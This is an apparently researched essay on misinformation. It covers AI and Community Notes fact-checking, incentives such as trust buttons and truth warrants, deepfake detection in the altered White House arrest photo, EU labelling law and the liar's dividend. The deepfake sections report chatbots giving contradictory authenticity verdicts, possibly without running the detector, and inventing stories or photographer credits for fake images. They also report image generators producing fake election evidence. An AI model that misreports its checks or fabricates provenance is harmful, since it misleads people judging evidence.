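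Two other studies differ on whether AI fact-checks work across party lines. University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026) describes experiments on 370 social media users in the United States and Britain. Labelling a fact-check as AI-generated made it more effective than a human one, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to both, so the AI fact-checks may still have persuaded them. LSE USAPP's *AI fact checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, based on an experiment with fictional social media posts. The studies measured different things, and people can stop engaging with a post without changing their minds about it.

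The more serious risk is that the bots will become less alike. The two bots in He and colleagues' study gave similar verdicts partly because both had instructions to cite fact-checking sites such as Snopes. A company that wanted to please one party could leave that instruction out, or tell its bot to distrust those sites. Its users would have little protection against false verdicts. Participants in these experiments lost nearly a full point of trust in true headlines when a bot called them false.

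## Corrections attached to posts and the cost of sharing falsehoods

When Grok contradicts a post in public, it can embarrass the poster as well as inform readers. A correction that the platform attaches to the post is harder to miss, so it should put more pressure on a poster who knows the caravan story is false.

Marsili's account of honest speech suggests why. He starts from costly signalling theory, which biologists developed to explain why animals' signals are usually reliable. Some sparrows have a patch of plumage that shows how well they fight, and other birds harass or exclude a sparrow whose patch is misleading. People often punish liars by believing them less. Gossip makes this punishment severe, because a liar can lose the trust of people who never heard the lie.

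Sharing a falsehood damages a person's reputation only if others notice the falsehood, know who is responsible and think less of that person. All three are less likely online. Readers see too many posts to check them properly, users can protect their real names with pseudonyms, and anyone can say that a repost wasn't an endorsement. Among like-minded people, a falsehood that fits the group's beliefs can even improve the sharer's standing. But online falsehoods are also easier to catch in some ways, because old posts stay searchable and a large audience includes more people who might spot a mistake.

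The account can be put as a simple inequality. A knowing sharer posts a falsehood if

*B* > *d* × *L*,

where *B* is what she gains from posting it, *d* is the chance that people she cares about find out it is false and blame her, and *L* is what she then loses. Suppose *B* is 3, *L* is 10 and *d* is 10%. Her expected loss is 1, so she posts. If a chatbot tells her privately that the story is false, none of these numbers changes. If a visible correction raises *d* to 50%, her expected loss is 5 and she doesn't post. But if her friends barely mind falsehoods and *L* is only 2, she posts despite the correction. If they admire her for defying fact-checkers, *L* is negative and the correction makes posting more attractive.

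Information shown only to the sharer could still deter her if it made her expect other people to find out too. In *Checking and Sharing Alt-Facts* (Henry, Zhuravskaya and Guriev, 2022), participants could share false statements on their own Facebook pages. Fact-checks reduced this sharing by about 45%, whether participants had to see them or could choose to. Some participants probably believed the statements until they read the fact-check, so the result doesn't show how people who knowingly share falsehoods respond. Each extra click needed to share a false statement also reduced sharing substantially, so even a little extra effort can deter people.

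### How a Community Note appears

*Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media* (Pilarski and Pröllochs, 2026) describes how Community Notes worked on X in mid-2025. A user registered as a contributor writes a short note explaining why a post is misleading, often with a link to a source. Other contributors can see the note and rate how helpful it is. Everyone else sees it only if contributors who have usually disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful.

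An algorithm decides whether they agree. In simplified form, it fits each rating as

rating = *i* + *f* × *g*,

where *f* is the rater's position on a scale estimated from past ratings, *g* is how strongly the note appeals to one end of that scale, and *i* is the note's helpfulness after allowing for that appeal. In practice, the scale closely matches left and right in politics.

Suppose 90 left-leaning raters have an *f* of −1 and 10 right-leaning raters have an *f* of 1. Note A gets 90 helpful votes, from all of the left-leaning raters and none of the right-leaning ones. Note B gets 70, from 70% of each group. A simple vote would favour note A, but note B has the higher *i*, at 0.7 compared with 0.5. The real algorithm also lowers the scores of notes with few ratings.

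Notes that don't score high enough stay hidden, and most proposed notes never appear. A true correction can stay hidden because one side dislikes it, most likely when it corrects a divisive claim that people share out of loyalty.

Since June 2024, any X user has been able to request a note on a post. If enough people request one within 24 hours of the post's publication, X alerts contributors with a good record of writing helpful notes. Pilarski and Pröllochs found that these alerts led those contributors to write notes sooner. They also found that posts that received requests averaged 4.8 million views, compared with 2.2 million for posts that received notes.

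### Notes written by AI

X now also lets people build AI programs that write notes. It labels these notes as AI-created and puts them through the same rating process, in which human raters decide whether a note appears.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested their own program from November 2025 to January 2026. The program searched the web and X for evidence about a post, including any pictures or video. If it found enough evidence to justify a note, it wrote one, ran quality checks and submitted it. It produced 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared these notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

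On a scale where "not helpful" counts as 0, "somewhat helpful" as 50 and "helpful" as 100, politically neutral raters scored the AI notes about 10 points higher than the human ones. The gap was nearly as large among left-leaning raters, but only about 1 point among right-leaning raters, whose agreement a left-leaning note would need. Raters tended to describe the AI notes as more neutral and better sourced. The advantage was larger for posts about health and conspiracy theories, and small or absent for posts about AI-generated content.

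Although the AI notes were rated better, only 13% of them appeared publicly, compared with 18% of the human notes. Timing probably explains much of the gap. X lets AI writers add notes to a post only after enough users have flagged it, and where a post had both kinds of note, about two thirds of the human notes came first. The median AI note got 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the median human note, and the algorithm penalises notes with few ratings.

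To make the comparison fairer, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 compared with 0.18, but were not significantly more likely to qualify for display. The study therefore shows that AI can write notes people find helpful, but not that more of these notes reach readers. Raters can also find an incorrect note helpful.

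### The corrected post

A note can slow the spread of the post it corrects, and it can also change what the poster does afterwards.

The evidence for the first is fairly good. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, review earlier studies in which displaying a note substantially reduced reposting and made authors more likely to delete the post. Readers may stop believing the post once they see the note, or they may not want their followers to see them share something with a correction attached. The reduction in reposting doesn't show which reason matters more.

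The main difficulty is delay, because a note has to wait for enough ratings from people who usually disagree. If *g* is the fraction of a post's eventual reposts that have already happened when the note appears, and the note then prevents a fraction *r* of the rest, it reduces total reposts by

(1 − *g*) × *r*.

Suppose a note halves later reposting. It would cut total reposts by 40% if it appeared after 20% of the reposts a post would otherwise get, but by only 10% if it appeared after 80% of them. An AI program could write a note within minutes of a post appearing, but that speed would help less while X makes AI writers wait for users to flag the post and every note has to wait for human ratings.

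### What the poster does next

Chuai and colleagues' study, first released in August 2026, followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a correction. It compared people who wrote 29,049 posts that received a public note with people who wrote 28,886 similar posts whose proposed notes stayed hidden. If both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, any difference that emerged afterwards should be an effect of the public note.

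After a first correction, the number of original posts fell by 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2.7% fall to a 2.6% rise. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini to identify misleading posts in the four days before and after the correction. The number of misleading posts rose by an estimated 3.8%, with an interval from a 0.7% fall to an 8.4% rise. The data are therefore more consistent with a moderate increase in misleading posts than with even a 1% fall.

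That limit is surprisingly tight, but it covers only a few days, and the model's mistakes could hide part of a real change. The study also left out reposts, which make up three quarters of what supersharers post. The researchers couldn't tell whether posters had seen the notes or had believed their own posts. Someone who thinks the note is wrong has little reason to change, so the result doesn't isolate people who knowingly share falsehoods.

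The quarter of accounts whose earlier posts had been the most misleading published 10.2% more original posts after a correction. Their misleading posts rose by 8.3%, but this increase was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for multiple comparisons. The proportion of their posts that were misleading didn't detectably change, so these accounts seem to have posted more in general.

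In the inequality, the notes probably raised *d*, but *L* may have been small. Chuai and colleagues cite earlier research in which corrected users' follower counts did not change meaningfully. They also found that these users' later posts drew fewer reposts and replies in the first week after a correction, so the users may have lost some attention. If so, the loss was too small to make them post less, or they didn't connect it with the note.

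A correction from another user may even do some harm. *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking* (Mosleh, Martel and colleagues, 2021) reports the Twitter experiment in which people shared worse content after being corrected. According to MIT News' *Does correcting online falsehoods make matters worse?*, the researchers found 2,000 users who had posted one of 11 false political stories. Automated accounts that looked human replied politely that the story might not be true and linked to Snopes.

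Over the next 24 hours, the quality of the news sources these users retweeted fell by about 1%. Their retweets also became slightly more partisan and about 3% more toxic, but their own tweets did not get worse. The effects were slightly larger when the correction seemed to come from someone in the user's own party, so hostility to the other side is an unlikely explanation. David Rand, one of the researchers, suggests that the correction shifted people's attention from accuracy to feelings such as embarrassment.

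If Rand is right, the corrected users felt a social penalty, but it didn't make them more careful. These effects are small and short-lived, and a reply from a stranger is more personal than a note from anonymous contributors. Still, neither study suggests that people behave better after being publicly corrected.

### A warning in advance

A threat can deter people who are never punished. If everyone on X is a little more careful because notes exist, users in both of the groups Chuai and colleagues compared will be more careful, and comparing them won't reveal the effect. To measure it, researchers would have to vary how aware people are of the threat.

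*The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2014) reports an experiment conducted before the November 2012 election with 1,169 state legislators from nine American states where the fact-checking site PolitiFact had a local partner. One group received three rounds of letters warning that a bad fact-check could damage their reputation and their chances of re-election. The letters included examples of claims PolitiFact had rated "pants on fire", its worst rating. A second group received letters saying only that researchers were studying the accuracy of politicians' statements, and a third received nothing.

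According to Reason's *Does Correcting Politicians Make Them More Truthful?*, 4 of the legislators who had received the warning (1.0%) had their accuracy questioned by PolitiFact or in news reports, compared with 21 of the others (2.7%). The warning didn't identify any particular claim as true or false, so it can't have worked by correcting legislators' beliefs about their claims. It could have made them fear the consequences or reminded them to check.

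The result depends on very few people. If the warned legislators had been criticized at the same rate as the others, about 10 or 11 of them would have been, so the letters seem to have prevented criticism of six or seven. The experiment also counted public criticism rather than falsehoods, and a legislator who said less would have attracted less criticism.

Politicians also have more to lose than most people on X. They speak under their own names, their opponents look for mistakes, and they need votes beyond their most loyal supporters. *The Reputational Penalty* (2025) reports three studies in which fact-checks about abortion worsened people's attitudes towards political figures who had spread misinformation. But the penalty may often be slight. In the 2020 election experiments by Coppock and co-authors, corrections barely changed how warmly people felt towards the politicians involved.

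### Buttons for trust and distrust

A platform could also change its incentives so that people gain more approval for sharing accurate posts than false ones. *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms* (Globig, Holtz and Sharot, 2023) tested this in six experiments with 951 participants by adding "trust" and "distrust" buttons to a simulated platform.

In the first experiment, 106 people, about half Democrats and half Republicans, reacted to 100 posts, half of them true. They pressed "distrust" more often on false posts than on true ones, by 15.6 percentage points, but the gap for "dislike" was only 3.4 points. "Trust" also separated true posts from false ones better than "like" did.

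A new group of 288 people then decided which of the same posts to share. After each share, they saw either a count of one reaction ("trust", "distrust", "like" or "dislike") or no reactions. Those who saw reactions believed they were live, but the numbers came from the first experiment. Participants who saw "trust" or "distrust" counts shared 18 percentage points more of the true posts than of the false ones. The difference was about 8 points for everyone else.

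In a later experiment that showed both "trust" and "distrust" counts, sharing discernment was 10 points with those counts, 4 with likes and dislikes, and 1 with no reactions. People did not share less overall, which matters to companies that make money from activity. The buttons may have done more than change the rewards, because in three of the four experiments that measured accuracy judgments, participants who saw trust reactions also judged the posts more accurately afterwards.

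One reviewer pointed out that Globig and colleagues had not registered their study in advance, though the main results held up in repeat experiments. A more serious concern is that the participants got their reactions from a politically mixed group of strangers, whereas a partisan's real followers might press "trust" for whatever helps their side. Republicans in the first experiment already used the trust buttons less accurately than Democrats. In a one-sided group, someone who knew the caravan story was false could still collect "trust" reactions for it, which would make it look more reliable.

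### Staking money on the truth

In *Truth warrants*, Nichols (2025) proposes a cost that doesn't depend on what followers think. A user who wants to vouch for a post puts up money as a warrant, and anyone can challenge the claim. The challenger gets the money if the claim turns out to be false, and the user gets it back if the claim is true. Warrants are optional, so people can still share jokes, opinions and doubtful stories.

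Nichols tested a simplified version with 1,490 social media users. To imitate a platform that rewards attention, Nichols paid participants 5 cents for sharing an interesting headline and deducted 5 cents for sharing a boring one, whether or not it was true. Some participants could also mark a headline as true at no risk. Others could mark one as true and earn another 10 cents if they were right, or lose 10 cents if they were wrong.

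| | True minus false headlines shared, in percentage points | True headlines shared for each false one |
|---|---|---|
| No warrants | −9.6 | 0.78 |
| Free warrants | about 0 | 1.00 |
| Warrants with money at stake | 22.9 | 1.64 |

The paid version increased sharing of true headlines by 24 points and reduced sharing of false ones by 8, compared with no warrants. Part of the increase may be due to the payment for being right. In the proposed system, someone who vouches for a true claim only gets her own money back, so she needs another reason to take the risk.

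A later experiment added a group whose members earned nothing for interesting headlines. Paying only for interesting headlines raised false sharing 27 points above that group's level. Adding paid warrants reduced the increase to 16 points, so warrants undid less than half of it.

### An AI judge and the choice not to take part

Nichols leaves open who should decide whether a challenged claim is true, but suggests randomly chosen juries as one possibility. A truthful AI could give a quick first verdict, with its evidence, and leave appeals to a jury. Its mistakes would matter more than those of an AI note writer, because its verdicts would have direct consequences for the user.

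Suppose each warrant puts $10 at stake and the AI wrongly rejects 5% of true claims. Honest users would lose an average of 50 cents per challenged claim, while someone who warranted plain falsehoods would lose an average of nearly $10 if the AI caught nearly all of them. Honest users might still stop offering warrants if all they gained was a little credibility. The AI would also make more errors on claims that mix fact and opinion. The professional fact-checkers in Renault and colleagues' study often disagreed with one another, so an AI judge could take people's money over questions with no agreed answer.

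People who knowingly share falsehoods can avoid the cost more simply by not offering a warrant. This would hurt them only if readers were suspicious of posts without one. In Nichols's second experiment, a "Shared & Warranted as True" label with money at stake raised the perceived accuracy of true headlines from 5.05 to 5.41 on a seven-point scale, but readers rated headlines marked only "Shared" about as accurate as unlabelled ones. The warrant labels also had no detectable effect on strong partisans, so someone posting to them would have lost little credibility by leaving the warrant off.

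Participants opted out less often than self-interest would predict. They could earn 5 cents by sharing an interesting false headline without a warrant, whether or not warrants put money at stake. Yet they shared 28% of these headlines without a warrant when money was at stake, compared with 39% when warrants were free. The stakes may have made them think about accuracy even when sharing without a warrant, where the stakes didn't apply. However, these participants were choosing among headlines for a few cents. A partisan who wants to hurt the Democrats with the caravan story has a stronger reason to post it, and already knows it is false without being prompted to think about accuracy.

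A poster on X can't refuse a Community Note in the same way, but she may be able to choose claims less likely to attract one. Among the most misleading accounts in Chuai and colleagues' study, misleading posts that were neither political nor highly toxic rose by 11.9% after a correction. Contributors pay particular attention to political posts, so these users may have been avoiding scrutiny, though the researchers say they can't establish this from their data.

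Platforms can also impose a penalty that doesn't depend on readers' opinions. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Twitter removed about 70,000 accounts with a record of spreading misinformation. Marsili cites research that found less misinformation on the platform afterwards, although the researchers couldn't fully separate the effect of the removals from that of the attack itself. Some of the people removed could still post the same claims elsewhere, to audiences that might welcome them.

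## Detecting deepfakes when the fake is no secret

A deepfake is a realistic picture, video or recording that someone has made or altered with AI. Some people post deepfakes without much caring whether anyone finds out, but most work on detection assumes that the maker wants to hide the use of AI, so that exposing it should spoil the deception. To see what detection achieves when people don't much care about exposure, we have to separate three questions that it tends to combine: whether someone used AI, whether what the picture conveys is false, and whether anyone is deceived. The answer to any one of these can be yes when the answers to the others are no.

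| Example | AI used? | Message false? | Anyone deceived? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A news site illustrates a real flood with an AI drawing, labelled as one | Yes | No | No |
| A teacher shows her class an old photograph with a false caption, as an example of a hoax | No | Yes | No |
| Readers reject a genuine photograph of a bombed school because an official calls it fake | No | No | Yes |

A perfect deepfake detector would flag the harmless drawing but not the photograph with the false caption. It could help with the bombed school, but only if readers trusted it more than they trusted the official.

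### The picture of the arrest

On 22 January 2026, federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, over a protest that had disrupted a church service in St Paul, Minnesota. According to The Journal's *White House shares altered image showing arrest of civil rights attorney* (2026), Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, posted a photograph of the arrest on X at 10:21 a.m. Eastern time, in which Levy Armstrong looks calm. At 10:54, the White House posted the same scene with her in tears and a caption calling her a "far-left agitator". CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest* reports that Vice President JD Vance reposted the tearful version.

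Reporters established the alteration mainly by comparing the two pictures. An officer's badge hangs in the same position in both, and the same lights shine through the curtain, so they can't be photographs from different moments. Levy Armstrong's lawyer, who was at the arrest, said she hadn't cried. The next day, Levy Armstrong released her own video of the arrest (Associated Press, 2026). The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026) describes image searches suggesting that the tearful version first appeared on the White House account.

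AI detection was less helpful. Google's image tools add an invisible marker called SynthID to their images, and Google tells people to check for it by asking its chatbot, Gemini. In The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026), reporters did this three times with the White House picture. Gemini first said that SynthID had found signs of Google's AI in it. Later that day it called the picture "an authentic photograph", and less than an hour after that it said that SynthID had found no sign of Google's AI.

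The *New York Times* tried a different detector, from Resemble.AI, which judged Noem's picture real and found signs of manipulation in the other. The digital rights group EFF reports that the newspaper also made nearly identical pictures by asking Gemini and Grok to alter the original. This shows that AI could easily have produced the tears, but it doesn't identify the tool used. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert, told CBS News that the White House had probably used AI but that the method was unclear.

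So the use of AI was the least certain part of the story, but it hardly mattered, because the picture would have been just as false if someone had added the tears by hand.

When people objected, Kaelan Dorr, the White House deputy communications director, replied on X: "Enforcement of the law will continue. The memes will continue." The White House never disputed that the picture was altered. Dorr's reply reads more like a show of strength than a defence. He didn't claim that the picture captured a larger truth, as Amy Kremer had about the picture of the girl in the boat.

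Whether the picture deceived anyone depends on who saw it. In the Associated Press article *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* (2026), Zach Henry, a Republican communications consultant, said that people who are always online would recognise it as a meme at once, while "your grandparents" might not. That is one consultant's impression, but NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* describes the picture as highly realistic, with no watermark and a change that is apparent only beside the original. David Rand, in the Associated Press article, found its purpose "much more ambiguous" than that of the cartoons the White House had posted before. He thought that calling it a meme was presumably meant to shield officials from criticism.

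Exposure therefore helped the audience, since anyone who read the coverage could learn that Levy Armstrong hadn't cried, but it did the White House little harm. Nearly everyone who followed the story found out, yet *d* × *L* in the inequality for knowing sharers stayed small because the people whose approval the White House wanted apparently didn't mind. Henry even saw an advantage in a fierce reaction, since it helps a post spread. Public exposure could then add to *B*, the gain from posting.

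### Three ways to detect a fake

A classifier, such as Resemble.AI's, is a program trained on many examples to tell genuine pictures from AI-made ones. It scores each picture based on the statistical traces that AI tools leave behind. Classifiers can be used on any picture, whoever made it, but they tend to do worse on pictures from new tools, and compression by platforms can blur the traces.

When fakes are rare, many of the pictures that an accurate classifier flags are still genuine. If 200 of 10,000 pictures are fake, a classifier that catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine pictures will flag 190 fakes and 490 genuine pictures. Only about 28% of the pictures it flags are fake.

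A watermark such as SynthID avoids most of this guesswork. As the AI tool makes a picture, it slightly adjusts it in a pattern that people can't see but a matching detector can find. In 2026, people shared a picture that seemed to show Senator Mitch McConnell in distress in a hospital bed. According to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*, Snopes found the SynthID watermark in the picture even though it had been screenshotted.

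But as eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* points out, the detector recognises only pictures from participating AI systems. OpenAI joined in May 2026, but a careful forger can still choose a tool that adds no watermark. So although a watermark is strong evidence that AI was used, the lack of one is only weak evidence that a picture is genuine.

The Levy Armstrong case also suggests a problem with using a chatbot to run the check. Gemini's second answer described her as "stoic" and didn't mention SynthID, so it may not have run the detector. Its first and third answers contradict each other, and The Intercept couldn't tell whether Gemini had falsely reported a watermark or missed a real one.

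The remaining method is a signed provenance record, which shows where a picture came from and how people have edited it. Many companies follow a standard from the industry group C2PA. A camera or editing program writes the record and adds a digital signature, a code computed from the record and the picture with a secret key. If someone later changes the record or the picture, the signature no longer matches.

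A screenshot doesn't copy these records, and platforms often strip them out when users upload a picture. A valid signature shows only that nobody has tampered with the record, so someone could stage a scene, photograph it with a signing camera and get a valid record of a misleading picture.

Companies have been slow to give the public working detectors. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, and the human rights group WITNESS tested 13 companies after new laws in California and the European Union took effect in August 2026. Seven seemed to have no dedicated public detector. Only one of the others had a detector that recognised every image made by the company's own AI tool.

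### Chatbots that know the claim is false but not the picture

A chatbot can be truthful about politics and still be bad at recognising deepfakes. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, tested both abilities between February and August 2026. Its researchers used the profiles and posts of people who deny election results to present six chatbots with false claims, including rigged voting machines and mass voter fraud (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). All six declined to endorse the claims, even when pressed.

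The chatbots sometimes got details wrong. Claude, for example, rejected the idea that someone could rig an election by bribing one election worker, but wrongly added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present. Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, quotes the Brennan Center's finding that half of the answers contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. Lawrence Norden, one of the researchers, told Hendrix he was hopeful that chatbots could handle new rumours too, because election conspiracy theories keep reusing old themes.

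The researchers then asked AI tools to make fake evidence for the same theories. Every tool they tested produced some convincing fakes, including a picture of someone stuffing ballots into a drop box and a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. When the researchers showed the fakes to chatbots and asked whether they were authentic, most chatbots got it wrong, even about images they had made. Norden said some chatbots made up stories about the events in the pictures or credited the fakes to real photographers.

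The chatbots had just rejected the theories behind the pictures, but judging the pictures themselves takes a different ability. A chatbot can reject a claim about voter fraud because it has read investigations of voter fraud, but it can't use what it has read to tell whether a new picture is genuine. In a report by the news agency AFP, carried by NDTV, Google's AI mode called a picture of a fugitive Philippine politician authentic, although someone had made it with Google's own AI. The head of a detection company told AFP that such models learn mainly from language and lack the specialised visual understanding needed to detect fakes.

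A reader might therefore do better to ask whether the event happened than whether the picture is real. If a picture shows a police raid on a voter registration drive, a chatbot can search for reports of the raid, though it won't find any if the raid is too recent for anyone to have reported it.

The easiest improvement would be for chatbots to check for the markers that other companies' tools already add. California's AI Transparency Act requires these markers, but most chatbots don't check for them, as Ahmed (2026) found in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*. Norden points out that the law doesn't require one company's markers to be readable by another company's tools.

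Some of these fakes have also become easier to make. The Brennan Center repeated its tests of six image generators in October 2026. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports that only OpenAI had made real safety improvements. ChatGPT now answered the requests with cartoons, but Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its pictures, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April.

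### How much of it does harm

AI-made content now accounts for nearly a quarter of everything Full Fact checks, according to its *What’s the harm?* (2026). AI's share of all misinformation may differ, because fact-checkers choose what to check and may be drawn to striking fakes.

Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a joint project with the University of Westminster, tried to estimate how much of this misinformation matters. The researchers examined 112 pieces of false or misleading AI content that people in Britain had seen tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026. They judged that 94 gave a substantially false or misleading impression and that the other 18 were inaccurate only in a narrow way.

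They then assessed whether each piece could contribute to specific harms, such as riots, financial scams or damage to health. They found substantive potential for harm in 46 pieces (41%) and little or none in 66 (59%). The researchers didn't measure actual harm, and they don't present the sample as representative. Still, if most AI fakes are fairly harmless, a detector that flags them all equally will often draw users' attention to content that doesn't matter.

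### Campaign advertisements

Some AI-made advertisements in the 2026 American elections would be hard to describe as simply true or false. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, describes a realistic advertisement from Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas. In it, an AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, makes remarks about God, Christianity and biological sex. Talarico had made similar remarks, but the campaign changed some of the wording and left out some context. Walker doesn't mention any disclosure on the advertisement.

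A detector could establish that the Talarico in the video is artificial, but the serious dispute is over whether he said those things and what he meant by them. That dispute would remain if an actor had read the same script. An AI system that compared the script with his original remarks would be more useful to voters than one that analysed the video. A truthful chatbot could make that comparison whether or not Paxton's campaign knew the script was misleading.

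In New York, Democrats asked election officials to investigate an AI advertisement from the Republican candidate for governor, alleging that it lacked the labels required on materially deceptive content. The Republican called it satire. Cartoonish videos promoting Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, worked more like memes and probably deceived no one about their origin. Walker reports that many states require disclosure on potentially deceptive advertisements and have looser rules for clear satire, while there is almost no federal law. Campaigns therefore have a reason to describe realistic fakes as satire, much as Dorr called the arrest picture a meme.

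### Whether labels work

Disclosure rules depend on people discounting a video once they know it is fake. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky tested this in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. Participants watched a deepfake in which someone appeared to confess to a crime or other wrongdoing, some after reading a warning that the video was fake. The warnings reduced the video's influence but didn't remove it. Even some participants who believed the warning relied on the confession when judging whether the person was guilty.

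The philosopher Cailin O'Connor made a similar point to Walker about campaign advertisements, saying that voters who see a video of a politician doing something bad may feel worse about the politician even if they recognise the video as synthetic. Voters usually know more about a candidate than Clark and Lewandowsky's participants knew about the person confessing, so the effect on an election could be smaller. But if the effect is real, a campaign could gain from a deepfake even if it labelled it honestly.

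Labels can also reduce sharing, sometimes of true content. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (2024), Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines to about 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people less willing to share it and less inclined to believe it, whether it was true or false and whether a person or an AI system had written it. Labelling a headline as false had an effect about three times as large.

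These were headlines, and people may treat pictures differently. But the result fits the distinction between how an item was made and whether it is true. If a label reduces the sharing of true and false items by the same amount, fewer falsehoods spread but sharing discernment doesn't improve. For someone who already knows a picture is fake, an AI label matters only if her followers think less of people who post AI-made pictures.

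### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed labelling rules. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 50*, sets separate duties for companies that provide AI systems and for organisations that use them.

Providers must ensure that the audio, images, video and text their systems generate carry a machine-readable marking and are detectable as artificial. Exceptions include standard editing. Organisations and professionals who use AI to make a deepfake must tell viewers that it is artificial. For evidently satirical, artistic or fictional work, they can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. When they publish AI-generated text to inform people about matters of public interest, they must also disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

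These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to begin marking their output. People must be able to notice the disclosure on a deepfake without a special tool, so a hidden watermark isn't enough. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

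If a European government used AI to add tears to a photograph of an arrest, it would have to disclose the alteration, because the law covers public authorities. Calling the picture a meme might at most let the government disclose this less intrusively.

One criticism of such rules is that they require labels based on where content came from rather than whether it deceives. The marking duty covers accurate AI illustrations as well as fraudulent ones. But a real video of a fire in one country needs no label when someone presents it as a missile strike in another, and neither does a picture faked without AI.

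The criticism is weaker against the rule on deepfakes. The law defines content as a deepfake only if it would falsely appear to be authentic or truthful, and under the Commission's guidance, this depends partly on what the intended audience expects. So the rule does consider deception, but mainly deception about whether a scene is real. An advertisement like Paxton's could carry a clear AI label and still misrepresent what the opponent meant.

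The law excludes personal, non-professional use, which is the more important gap when people knowingly share falsehoods. The Commission's example is someone who makes deepfakes and spreads them on social media in a personal capacity. Those pictures may still carry the providers' hidden markings, but Article 50 does not require the person posting them to disclose that they are deepfakes.

### When genuine evidence becomes deniable

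The spread of deepfakes also helps people who want to deny something real. In 2017, the Spanish foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, responded to pictures of police violence in Catalonia by saying that he had seen fake photos. Researchers call the benefit a speaker gets from dismissing genuine evidence as fake the liar's dividend.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) measured this effect in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real scandals involving four politicians, most from a written report and some from a video. Some then read a reply, written by the researchers, in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. One kind of reply stressed that nobody can know what to believe any more, and another blamed political opponents and asked supporters to rally round.

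Both kinds of reply to written reports raised support for the politician among people of different political leanings. They helped the politician more than apologising or staying silent, and at least as much as a simple denial. Replies to video mostly failed, though in one study blaming opponents helped even though participants had seen the video.

The result for video is encouraging but may be out of date. Schiff and colleagues first submitted the paper in April 2022, when convincing AI video was far rarer. If people have since learned to doubt video, it may now protect the truth less well than it did in these experiments.

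More surprisingly, the replies didn't consistently make participants doubt the scandal, and they generally didn't lower trust in the media. Some people may therefore have supported the politician more while still believing the story, so accurate beliefs apparently aren't enough to hold a politician to account. Schiff and colleagues suggest that supporters may use the claim that a story is fake as a reason to stand by him, and that some of this may be expressive responding.

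Proving that genuine material is genuine can therefore matter even where exposing fakes achieves little. Nobody could embarrass the White House by revealing that its picture was fake, because it didn't defend the picture as real. But a politician who calls a real video fake needs at least some of his audience to think he could be right. Solid proof that the video is genuine removes that possibility.

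Soon after posting a fake image, the White House needed people to believe that other pictures were real. When NOTUS asked about its use of altered images, a spokesperson insisted that photographs of immigration detainees Trump had shown reporters that week "were not digitally altered". A signed record from the camera would have been better evidence than the spokesperson's word.

Suppose that 90 genuine videos of politicians behaving badly are in circulation along with 10 fakes, and viewers can't tell them apart. A viewer should think any one of them is 90% likely to be genuine. If the number of fakes rises to 90, that probability falls to 50%, and a politician can plausibly dismiss a genuine video as a deepfake.

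Now suppose that 60 of the genuine videos and one staged fake carry a valid signed record. A signed video is then 60/61, or about 98%, likely to be genuine, which protects people who have signed records. But the unsigned videos are 30 genuine ones and 89 fakes, so each is only about 25% likely to be genuine, which makes evidence from people without signed records easier to dismiss.

That could matter most to people who film the authorities on whatever phone they have. Levy Armstrong's husband recorded her arrest. If his phone added no signed record and viewers had come to expect one, officials could have called his video the fake.
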